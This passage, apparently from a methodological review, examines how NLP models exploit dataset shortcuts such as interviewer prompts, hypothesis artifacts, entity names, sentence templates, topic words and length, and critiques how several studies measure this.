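Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 and added two corpora. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ to 275 interviews with 86 that an automated version of Ellie conducted, so results on the two are not independent. ANDROIDS, the Italian corpus, is a better check on whether the effect is general. Clinicians supplied its diagnoses, and the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. The development scores, again macro F1, were:

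| Corpus | Model | Participant only | Interviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | GCN | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | GCN | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | GCN | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The ANDROIDS result is the most striking, but the GCN scored 0.93 from participants' words, which suggests that much of the Longformer's gap came from its poor use of those words. The ANDROIDS figures are averages over five splits of the corpus.

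On DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, the interviewer-only GCN concentrated on "How do you cope with that?", "Do you still go to therapy?" and "Do you feel therapy is useful?". On ANDROIDS, it used prompts about the participant's family, work and past week. It is less obvious why these prompts would separate the groups, because an interviewer could ask anyone about their family.

Transcription errors may partly explain the score of 0.98. ANDROIDS comes without transcripts, so the team cut out the audio between the participant's turns, treated it as the interviewer's speech and ran it through speech-recognition software. They did the same for E-DAIC, where one transcript has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!", presumably a recognition error. If such errors, or stray words from the participant, were more common in one group, a model could learn from them. The team acknowledges that transcription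 noise could affect the comparison. The score therefore shows that something in the interviewer's side of the transcript separates the groups, but the difference may not be only in the choice of questions.

The development scores are also probably too high, because the team used them to pick each model's best configuration. Results on the official test sets were mixed. On DAIC-WOZ, the Longformer did worse with the interviewer's words (0.53) than with the participant's (0.68), while the GCN did slightly better with the interviewer's (0.62 against 0.59). On E-DAIC, the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participant's, and the GCN did at least as well with the interviewer's words as with the participant's.

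Watawana and colleagues suggest that the Longformer's reversal on DAIC-WOZ could mean that models which take context into account are less prone to the shortcut. This doesn't seem right. The interviewer-only Longformer had only prompts to learn from, so its low score means it failed to learn a cue that worked on new interviews. It does not show that a Longformer given both speakers' turns would ignore the prompts.

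Chance could also explain the reversal. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) could use 45 of the 47 interviews in the DAIC-WOZ test set for *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, and only 14 of those 45 participants were depressed. Even on the same 35 development interviews, the Longformer trained on Ellie's prompts scored 0.84 in the 2024 study and 0.73 in the 2026 one, a larger difference than most of the gaps between speakers.

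Lin asked 11 open models with no training on these interviews to rate depressive symptoms from the interviewer's speech alone. Their median AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen depressed participant above one who isn't depressed, was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The prompts seem to reveal little unless a model can learn from labelled interviews which follow-ups matter. However, the largest model had about 21 billion parameters, and a frontier model might infer more.

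Kang and colleagues keep Ellie's words out of their text model, but a separate model uses the timing of the conversation, including how long her turns last. Her follow-up questions may differ in length from her routine ones, so the length of her turns could carry some of the same information as her words.

Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, keep the questions and train their model to hide which of seven types each one belongs to. If a question about current therapy shares a type with a question that Ellie asks everyone, the model could still tell them apart. They also had GPT-4o write extra training interviews by rephrasing the participants' answers and leaving the questions unchanged, so the new interviews reproduce any link between the questions and the labels.

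### Whether models use the cues

A successful partial-input test shows that a cue exists, but a model that has the full input may not rely on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge where other systems went wrong, repeats this warning. The warning applies to both interview studies, which trained a separate model for each speaker. Their results make it plausible that the earlier gains from adding Ellie's prompts came from the shortcut, but neither study tests what a model relies on when it is given both speakers' turns.

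Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full NLI models rely on artifacts by evaluating them on the SNLI examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of three models scored 72.7% on these and 93.4% on the rest. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts, but examples without an obvious cue may also be harder for other reasons.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and edited each premise to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before. In one pair, the premise changed from a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding one through the Sahara, so the hypothesis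 "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" went from a contradiction to an entailment.

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was right on about 73% of the edited pairs, compared with 91% of ordinary test pairs. It therefore used the premise most of the time. The paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. The drop from 91% could reflect some reliance on the hypothesis, or the edited pairs may simply be harder. Accuracy was about 75% on another 300 examples from a related task.

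Editing premises by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automate the process by replacing the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right answer becomes "neutral". They measure how often a model changes its answer on pairs it originally labelled as entailment or contradiction. Deleting the premise would be less informative, because the model might be reacting to the unfamiliar format.

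Researchers who tested models on ten datasets found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset, and that models did not always use an available cue. When the researchers put more solved examples in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose, but it also relied more on partial input. GPT-3 is now an old model, but this result shows that in-domain accuracy and reliance on a shortcut can rise together.

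The swap would need adjusting for MedNLI, because a replacement premise would describe another intensive-care patient, and "the patient is healthy" would often contradict that premise too. A model that uses the premise could then correctly give the same answer.

### Why a low score does not clear a corpus

A partial-input test can also miss a cue. Feng and colleagues showed this by altering SNLI. They made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with all three labels, so it cannot beat chance. A model that also gets the premise can label every example correctly without understanding language.

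A premise-only test would expose this trick, so they designed another version with one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Only the combination identifies the label, so premise-only and hypothesis-only tests both miss the trick, yet a model that sees both sentences can use it to label every example correctly.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier that read only hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, which means it solved about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. Given "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", it correctly answered "contradiction". They call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a human reader. That is debatable here, since people tend to smile at cameras, but the model still answered correctly without the rest of the premise.

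Recent papers still draw stronger conclusions from this test than it can support. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a corpus about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random answers, and concludes that the corpus is robust against simple artifacts. But a model that gives the same label to every example in a balanced three-label corpus gets a macro F1 of about 17%, so a score below chance may only mean that the model kept repeating one answer. The test also used instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3, which cannot learn the habits of the people who wrote the corpus's hypotheses unless they are first trained on those hypotheses.

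*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) rules out hypothesis-only artifacts because performance fell sharply when models lost access to the premises. The relevant comparison is between the hypothesis-only score and chance, because performance can fall sharply even on a dataset full of artifacts. On SNLI, which is such a dataset, RoBERTa's accuracy drops from 91% to 70% without the premises.

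The models in that test had also trained on a different corpus. This kind of test can reveal cues that two corpora share. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), for example, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI correctly labeled 88% of the examples whose hypotheses GPT-4 wrote. But this kind of test cannot detect cues that exist only in the corpus being tested, because the model was not trained on that corpus.

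## Experiments that alter names, wording or sentence structure

Partial-input tests show whether the remaining text contains a cue. To find out whether a trained model uses a cue, researchers can change only the cue and see whether the prediction changes.

Names are easier to change than wording or sentence structure. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) bases such swaps on the principle that if a sentence contains enough evidence to settle the label, the prediction should be the same whatever name appears in it. Some tasks don't meet this condition. For example, if a model has to judge whether a patient is on a blood thinner, replacing "warfarin" with another drug can change the right answer.

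### New names in biomedical text

Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, studied models that mark the names of diseases or chemicals in medical research articles. Biomedical databases give each disease or chemical an identifier, which allowed them to sort the names in each test set into three groups:

- Memorised names also occur in the training data.
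- New synonyms are unfamiliar names for a concept that the training data contain under another name, such as "Motrin" for ibuprofen.
- New concepts do not occur in the training data under any name.

Between 62% and 65% of the test names were in the memorised group. A simple list of the training names found 89% to 97% of these and none of the others. The neural models did much better than the list on unfamiliar names, but still missed many. The table gives percentage recall for BERT and BioBERT, a version of BERT with further pretraining on medical articles.

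| Corpus | Model | Memorised | New synonym | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI (diseases) | BERT | 95.0 | 79.0 | 70.7 |
| NCBI (diseases) | BioBERT | 95.5 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
| BC5CDR (diseases) | BERT | 91.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| BC5CDR (diseases) | BioBERT | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals) | BERT | 97.0 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals) | BioBERT | 97.8 | 82.1 | 87.0 |

The extra medical text added less than two points on memorised names and up to 13 on new concepts. An overall score shows little of this benefit because memorised names make up most of the test sets.

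A model may have lower recall on new names because it uses a shortcut or because those names are harder. To distinguish these causes, Kim and Kang read 100 of BioBERT's errors on unfamiliar disease names and attributed 36 of them to the way individual words were labelled in training. For example, "encephalopathy" was always the first word of a disease name in the training data, and the model failed to mark the whole of "acute encephalopathy".

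They also collected 5,000 sentences that mention COVID-19, a disease absent from both corpora. BioBERT found 45.7% of the mentions after training on NCBI and only 3.4% after training on BC5CDR. When they changed "COVID-19" to "COVID" and left the rest of each sentence unchanged, recall rose to 85.8% and 55.1%, respectively. They concluded that the unusual form of the name was the main obstacle.

The scoring may exaggerate this effect. The software splits "COVID-19" into "COVID", a hyphen and "19", and a prediction counts as correct only if it covers the whole name. A model that marked only "COVID" would therefore fail before the change and succeed after it.

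Changing the training data gave clearer evidence, because the test stayed the same. The NCBI training set contains one disease name similar in form to "COVID-19", "EA-2". After Kim and Kang shortened it to "EA", recall on COVID-19 fell from 45.7% to 11.2%. In BC5CDR, replacing ten abbreviations with invented names such as "IST-5" raised recall from 3.4% to 27.6%. In corpora of this size, a handful of names can greatly affect what a model recognises.

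Kim and Kang then tried to reduce the reliance on word statistics without adding data. For each word, they calculated b, the share of its training occurrences under each label, and combined it with the model's own probabilities p:

p̂ₖ = pₖbₖ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ

Training adjusts the model so that the combined probability p̂ fits the correct labels, but at test time the model uses only its own probability p. Suppose there are two labels, the model gives each a probability of 50%, and 95% of a word's occurrences have the first label. The combined probability of the first label is then 95%, so examples with that label change the model little, while examples with the other label have a strong effect.

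For BioBERT, this correction raised recall by 0.6 to 2.2 points on new synonyms and by 1.0 to 2.0 points on new concepts. Recall on memorised names fell by about a point, and overall F1 fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The gains are small, and the NCBI test set has only 81 mentions of new concepts, so a two-point gain on them is fewer than two mentions. Recall on COVID-19 rose from 45.7% to 47.3%, while adding ten invented names to the NCBI training data had raised it to 56.6%. The corrected model also marked some fragments, such as "Loss of", as diseases.

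The evidence on models newer than BERT and BioBERT is less direct. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to mark names in news text. Replacing label words such as "LOC" with arbitrary letters changed average F1 by less than 0.2 points, and they concluded that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the names stayed the same. A model that has memorised Havel as a person only has to learn that "B" now means person. Kim and Kang's three-way split would be a better test.

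The newer models also had no advantage on GENIA, a biomedical corpus, where the best scored four F1 points below the best older specialised model. Unfamiliar concepts are even harder when the task is to identify which concept a text mentions. *MA-COIR* (2025) reports recall of more than 50% on concepts seen in training and close to zero on unseen ones. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) found that training on text labelled by a language model brought predictions closer to the unseen concept in a hierarchy of terms, but presents such text as a supplement to manual labels.

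### Replacing entities in relation extraction

A relation-extraction model can often guess how two entities are related without reading the sentence. Given "Steve Jobs" and "Apple", for instance, "founder" is a good guess. He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, built a benchmark called DREB to make such guesses fail. They took the test sentences from TACRED, a general-purpose corpus, and from two revised versions of it, and changed the names as follows:

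1. Replace the entities in each sentence with others of the same type from Wikidata, a public database.
2. Use a classifier trained on names alone to select replacements that give little indication of the relation.
3. Generate several versions and keep the one that GPT-2, an early language model, finds most predictable, as a check on naturalness.

The relation labels stay the same. The table shows F1 for LUKE, a pretrained model with special representations for entities, before and after He et al. applied their own correction method, MixDebias.

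| Corpus | LUKE, original names | LUKE, DREB | With MixDebias, original names | With MixDebias, DREB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 70.8 | 44.4 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| TACREV | 80.2 | 50.6 | 80.9 | 72.9 |
| Re-TACRED | 88.9 | 39.4 | 88.0 | 77.7 |

LUKE scored best on the original Re-TACRED and worst on the altered version, so a high in-domain score did not show that the model was independent of names.

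The size of these drops depends on how researchers choose the new names. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) also replaced names with others of the same type, but did not select them for low bias. LUKE's F1 on TACRED fell by 7 points in that test, compared with 26 in DREB. It fell by 1.6 points on REFinD, a financial corpus, and by 5.1 on BioRED, a biomedical one. DREB is therefore better treated as a stress test than as a forecast of performance on ordinary new names.

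Both sets of altered sentences may also contain errors unrelated to shortcuts. Filtering with GPT-2 can remove clumsy sentences, but a fluent sentence may still name the wrong company as the maker of the iPhone. If a model fails on such a sentence, the factual error could be the reason.

MixDebias works mainly by replacing names during training and penalising the model when its predictions change. Without that component, LUKE's score on the altered TACRED falls back to 45.8. The new names come from the training set itself, so the method needs no outside data. However, the training uses the same kind of change as the benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to other shortcuts.

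Mensah and colleagues found that a cruder remedy, hiding the names altogether, lowered LUKE's F1 on BioRED from 56.9 to 53.2 with the original names and from 51.8 to 40.2 with replacements. Their own method blends random noise into the model's representation of each name, which keeps some of the information. It raised F1 to 61.2 with the original names and 58.7 with replacements.

With RoBERTa, the same method raised F1 on BioRED from 57.7 to 63.0 with the original names and from 47.9 to 52.5 with replacement names. The gap between the two scores grew slightly, from 9.8 to 10.5 points. The model became more accurate on unfamiliar names, but there is no sign that it relied less on familiar ones.

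### Sentence structure as a cue

Sentence structure can also become associated with a subject if a corpus repeats the same constructions. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such an association in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They grouped facts derived from Wikipedia by kind, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and called each kind a domain, which is narrower than the usual sense of the word.

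Each domain had its own template, a fixed sequence of part-of-speech tags such as verb, adverb and noun. The team fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. They tested each pair of entities in its own domain's template and in templates from other domains, using five versions of the wording. The examples below belong to the country template and would follow a subject such as "Paris", except in the paraphrase, where the subject comes at the end. The scores are accuracy for the instruction-tuned 7B model.

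| Condition | Change | Example | Own template | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | similar words, same tags | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | opposite words, same tags | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.90 | 0.49 |
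| Disfluent | random words, same tags | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | same meaning, new structure | "a fundamental association exists between" | 0.75 | 0.63 |

With the exact wording, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the template came from another domain. The drops were larger for the 1B model (0.93 to 0.42) and the 13B model (0.94 to 0.40), so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

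The high antonym scores suggest that what the prompt asserted had little effect on the models' answers. They still answered "France" when the wording was supposed to deny the connection with Paris. But the country example may not reverse the meaning at all, because to "lack a detachment" is arguably to be attached. Other examples, such as "rarely connects to", do reverse it, but an unfinished negative sentence has no single correct ending.

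Memorised strings can explain at most part of the results. The 7B model scored 0.91 when synonyms replaced the original words, which a model that had memorised whole prompts should not be able to do. Accuracy fell sharply when the template changed, although a model that had memorised only that Paris goes with France should succeed with any template.

The models may instead have memorised a few common words in fixed positions. The exact, synonym and antonym versions of the country prompt all contain "is", "to" and "a" in the same positions. The disfluent version keeps the sequence of part-of-speech tags but only one of those words, and accuracy falls to 0.22. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on syntax should also score highly on disfluent prompts. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the models rely on a familiar sentence pattern than that they rely on part-of-speech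 tags alone.

The vague wording is a further problem with the design. The team chose it so that phrases like "is located in" would not reveal the domain, but it left the template as the main indication of which fact the prompt required. A person has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, and all of these fit "a fundamental association". In one case, the model completed a sentence about the United Kingdom with "England" where the expected answer was "London", although the wording fits both. The experiment shows that models can learn a structural cue when they need one, but not that they prefer structure when the meaning is also clear.

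Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that syntax and meaning are hard to separate completely. The same difficulty affects argument mining experiments that delete function words, since a word like "because" is part of both the grammar and the argument. One way to avoid nonsense is to use only natural sentences that share a structure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) generated sentences from templates, discarded templates that regularly produced odd ones, and kept 2,098 sentences in 96 templates. This makes the text more natural but limits the study to structures that can express many meanings.

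Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models, using prompt templates from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data. For each input, they counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. After they replaced words with synonyms, accuracy on a tweet sentiment task was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2 7B, and 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

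This procedure would produce a gap even in a model that did not use syntax, because the in-domain prompts are ones the model has already answered correctly. It will probably do better on close variants of those than on variants of prompts it got wrong. The samples also seem very small, since the tweet scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 are consistent with groups of 6 to 16 answers. OLMo-2 is the only model confirmed to have trained on these data, and the study did not include reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

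### Automatic searches for shortcuts

All these experiments require someone to suspect a cue first. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to automate that step for sentiment classifiers. They listed the words that a model weighted most heavily, as measured by attention scores, and looked for those that mattered in one corpus but not in another. "Spielberg", for example, might matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews.

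Genuine specialist words also look like shortcuts, because they too are rare in other corpora. "Delicious" is good evidence in a restaurant review but rarely appears in a film review. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each suspect word with synonyms and kept as suspects the words whose replacement changed accuracy most. In one review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. Some of the synonyms were not equivalent, such as "ipod" for "iPhone". Specialist words are likely to be mistaken for shortcuts more often in medicine, where much of the legitimate vocabulary is absent from other corpora.

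Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system that looks for patterns as well as single words. On the NLI corpus MultiNLI, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never" or "not".
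2. The system checks and repairs the code, then removes duplicates. This reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
3. It tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, repeats the test on examples it had set aside, and selects ten patterns.
4. It checks whether the trained model predicts the associated label too often on counterexamples.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
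6. The system measures how much the edit lowers the model's probability for the associated label. A pattern counts as verified if the average drop is more than three percentage points and statistically significant.

Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability BERT assigned to entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the code defined overlap. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability BERT assigned to contradiction by about 8 points. Only BERT used three of the patterns, all involving contradiction, so two models can learn different shortcuts from the same corpus.

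The pattern that failed for both models combined a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest association with its label, so Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a model need not use a strong correlation in its training data. Their claim is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by about 7 points, almost as much as removing negation. The test used only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation, which was too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

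The edits are fairly reliable. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from MultiNLI and from a corpus of online comments, and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But an edit also changes other features of the text. Removing word overlap from an entailed pair means paraphrasing it, and the model may become less confident because the paraphrase is harder to follow. The system also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, which Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge can exaggerate the effect of each.

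A pattern can have a verified effect without being a shortcut. In the online comments, where the task is to detect toxicity, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a good model should respond to them.

In film reviews, UNMASK found many sentiment words associated with the labels, but by its criteria BERT used none of the 13 patterns that UNMASK could test. Each edit has to keep the sentiment, so it would replace "terrible" with another negative expression. An unchanged prediction therefore shows only that the model does not depend on those particular words.

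Ravuru and Srivastava also used the verified patterns to correct the models, changing how they were trained rather than adding the edited examples to the training data. The best method raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a challenge set that tests reliance on word overlap, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed within 1.2 points of the original. On the online comments, using the patterns in place of hand-labelled groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used human labels.

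A full run on MultiNLI cost less than $10 in model fees, so expense is unlikely to be an obstacle for most specialist corpora. Privacy rules could prevent a hospital from sending its notes to GPT-4o, but Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search with an open-weight model, which the hospital could host itself. Sample size is a more serious limit, because the "always" and "never" pattern yielded only 27 usable pairs from 5,000 examples. At the same rate, a corpus of 500 would yield about three.

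## Tests on corpora the model was not trained on

Testing a model on a second corpus can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, because a cue peculiar to the first corpus should stop working on the second. But scores can also fall for other reasons, such as a different definition of the labels.

### Seventeen argument-mining corpora

Feger and colleagues applied this test to argument mining on a large scale. They reviewed 52 datasets and kept 17 English ones that separate arguments from other sentences. The texts include Wikipedia articles, essays, medical abstracts, earnings calls, presidential debates and tweets. The procedure was:

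1. Draw 850 arguments and 850 other sentences from each corpus, and split them into 1,020 for training, 340 for development and 340 for testing.
2. Fine-tune a model on one corpus.
3. Test it on all 17.
4. Do this for every corpus and four models, and run the whole experiment three times with new samples.

The four models were BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP. WRAP had extra pretraining that taught it to group texts by whether they contain inferences or information, which was originally done for work on tweets.

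Within a single corpus, the best model's macro F1 averaged 0.79. When the training and test corpora differed, 97% of the results fell below that average, 62% were under 0.65, and 8% were under 0.5, roughly the score from random guessing.

The 97% figure makes transfer look somewhat worse than it is. Eight of the 17 corpora have in-corpus scores below 0.79, so a model trained on another corpus could match the best in-corpus result on any of these eight and still count among the 97%. For instance, a model trained on Wikipedia talk pages scored only 0.65 on them.

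Some pairs transferred well. A model trained on SCIARK, a corpus of scientific texts, scored 0.82 on the medical abstracts of ABSTRCT, where the best in-corpus score was 0.89. AEC, a corpus of online debates, was at the other extreme. It had the highest in-corpus score, 0.96, but its best transfer score was 0.63. Its labels depend on five markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that".

### Removing the function words

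To find out what the models had learned, Feger and colleagues deleted function words such as "because" and "against", other very common words, discourse markers and punctuation. This removed about half the words in each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The deleted words carry much of an argument's structure, so a model that recognises arguments by their structure should do worse without them.

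The table shows average macro F1 before and after the deletion. The last two columns are for models trained on 16 corpora together and tested on the seventeenth.

| Model | One training corpus | Words removed | 16 training corpora | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

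Of the four models trained on a single corpus, only WRAP had a statistically significant drop in score when function words were removed. The other three evidently got most of their score from the remaining words, which mainly convey a sentence's topic. The in-corpus results were similar. The best model's average fell only from 0.79 to 0.73 without function words, and AEC alone accounts for about a third of that drop.

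Topic words are a plausible shortcut because they vary between corpora. Any two of the corpora share more than 73% of their function words but only 7% to 36% of their whole vocabulary. Within a corpus, arguments and other sentences also tend to use different content words, so a model can learn the arguments' topics instead of how they work.

But the deletion test has weaknesses. A model that scores 0.57 is close to guessing, so deleting words can't lower its score much. Topic words peculiar to one corpus also can't explain why a model does better than chance on another. That small advantage may come from topics that several corpora share, such as abortion and vaccination, or from content words that are useful in any argument. It may also come from length, since arguments averaged 24 words and other sentences 20, and deleting half the words would leave most of that difference.

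Function words can also be the shortcut. On AEC, deleting them cut the best score from 0.96 to 0.59. The models had probably learned the five markers, although by the logic of the test the drop would suggest that they had learned to recognise arguments.

### Training on the other sixteen corpora

Joint training raised every model's average transfer score by 0.05 to 0.08. The true gain is probably about 0.01 larger, because the averages for training on a single corpus seem to include the 17 in-corpus results.

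After joint training, WRAP, RoBERTa and BERT performed significantly worse when the function words were removed. Feger and colleagues conclude that joint training reduces reliance on shortcuts. These losses are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because the loss grew with joint training only for RoBERTa (from nothing to 0.03) and BERT (from 0.02 to 0.03), and shrank slightly for WRAP.

The models also scored further above 0.5 after joint training, so their scores had further to fall. As a share of the score above 0.5, WRAP's loss from removing the function words fell from almost half to a quarter, BERT's stayed between a fifth and a quarter, and only RoBERTa's rose. All four models kept at least three-quarters of their above-chance score without the function words, so they still seem to have relied mainly on content words.

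It is also unclear why joint training helped. The joint training set had 16,320 sentences, 16 times as many as a single corpus, and the researchers did not control for size. Training on 1,020 sentences drawn from all 16 corpora would have shown whether variety helps when the amount of data stays the same. They also used labelled development sentences from the target corpus to choose training settings, so the target was not completely unseen.

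Training on more corpora did not always help. For ABSTRCT, the best score after joint training was 0.74, but training on SCIARK alone gave 0.82. One well-matched corpus can apparently be more useful than a pool of 16 that includes it. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar limit for programs that detect machine-written text. Pooling benchmarks did not fully remove the drop in performance on a benchmark left out of training.

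On average, the best jointly trained model still scored 0.12 below the best model trained on the target corpus itself. The joint training set contained no sentences from the target, so this gap doesn't measure how much adding outside data to the target's own data lowers in-domain performance. Measuring that requires training on both. *AMELIA* (Savingy and Yun, 2025) did so by fine-tuning one model on 19 argument datasets, and reported no loss.

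WRAP's results suggest that pretraining for the task helps, but they depend partly on TACO, the corpus of tweets. WRAP was designed for Twitter, and two members of the same team built both WRAP and TACO. After joint training, WRAP scored 0.76 on TACO, while the other models scored 0.55 to 0.65. Without TACO, WRAP's average lead over RoBERTa halves to less than 0.01.

### Length in fake news and sarcasm

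Haroon tested XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on three pairs of corpora, training it on each corpus and testing it on the other in the pair. The Urdu model trained on Ax-to-Grind called almost every article in the second corpus, Notri-Fact, fake. This could be because the model learned to label long articles as fake. Both the real and the fake articles in Notri-Fact are, on average, even longer than the fake ones in Ax-to-Grind.

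In the other direction, a model trained on Notri-Fact scored an F1 of 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind, compared with 0.929 for a model trained on Ax-to-Grind itself. This asymmetry fits the length explanation, because training on Notri-Fact is unlikely to teach a model a length rule.

Haroon also retrained the Ax-to-Grind model with every article cut to at most 50 words, and the in-domain F1 fell only to 0.922. This does not show how much the original model relied on length, because real articles average 35 words and many would still be shorter than the truncated fake ones. Cutting the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words would be a more direct test. If the model was relying on length, many of its predictions should change from fake to real.

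Length is a less convincing explanation for the English results. A model trained on WELFake, a collection from four sources, had an accuracy of 0.500 on a balanced sample of ISOT, the same as giving every article one label. Haroon suggests that length contributed, because WELFake's fake articles average 893 words and its real ones 679. But the model received only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each article, and the average WELFake article has 1,127, so its input left out most of the difference in length. Publisher style is a more plausible cause, because all of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters.

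A sarcasm model trained on forum posts scored 0.642 on tweets, which Haroon describes as a drop of 14.6 points from its score on forum posts. The fairer comparison is with a model trained on tweets, which scored 0.688, so training on forum posts instead of tweets lowered the score by 4.6 points.

The opposite experiment, training on tweets, provides no usable evidence. The paper reports in one place that repeated runs led to the same collapse, and in another that a technical error prevented the experiment from finishing. It attributes the collapse to tweets being much shorter than forum posts, but ironic and non-ironic tweets both average about 14 words, so a model trained on them could not have learned to use length as a sign of irony.

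### Wrong thresholds

A model that gives almost every text the same label may still rank the texts well. When Verma tested DistilBERT on new topics within ISOT, it labelled nearly every article fake and its F1 fell to 0.26. Yet its AUC was 0.965, and the best possible threshold would have raised F1 to 0.80. The model could still largely separate the classes, but its threshold was wrong for the new articles. Haroon reports no measure of ranking, so a poorly placed threshold could also explain part of the collapses in that study.

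In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) examined this problem with five emotion labels that appear in three corpora: GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). They trained a single RoBERTa model with a separate set of outputs for each corpus, then compared the outputs on the same texts.

The BRIGHTER output marked 71% of BRIGHTER's test texts as fearful, and the GoEmotions output marked 8%, but the two ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. For surprise, the XED and BRIGHTER outputs ranked the texts much less similarly, with a correlation of only 0.33, and changing the thresholds cannot correct a difference in ranking.

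They also trained a separate model on each corpus and tested it on the other two. The model trained on XED had an average F1 of 0.023 on BRIGHTER. Choosing new thresholds using labelled BRIGHTER examples raised its F1 to 0.562, not far below the 0.702 of a model trained on BRIGHTER. New thresholds did not help the XED model on GoEmotions, where its F1 stayed at 0.17, compared with 0.57 for a model trained on that corpus.

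A very low F1 on a second corpus is poor evidence of a shortcut until the researcher has checked how well the model ranks the examples. A drop in ranking performance is better evidence, but it can also occur because the labels mean different things in the two corpora.

### Different definitions

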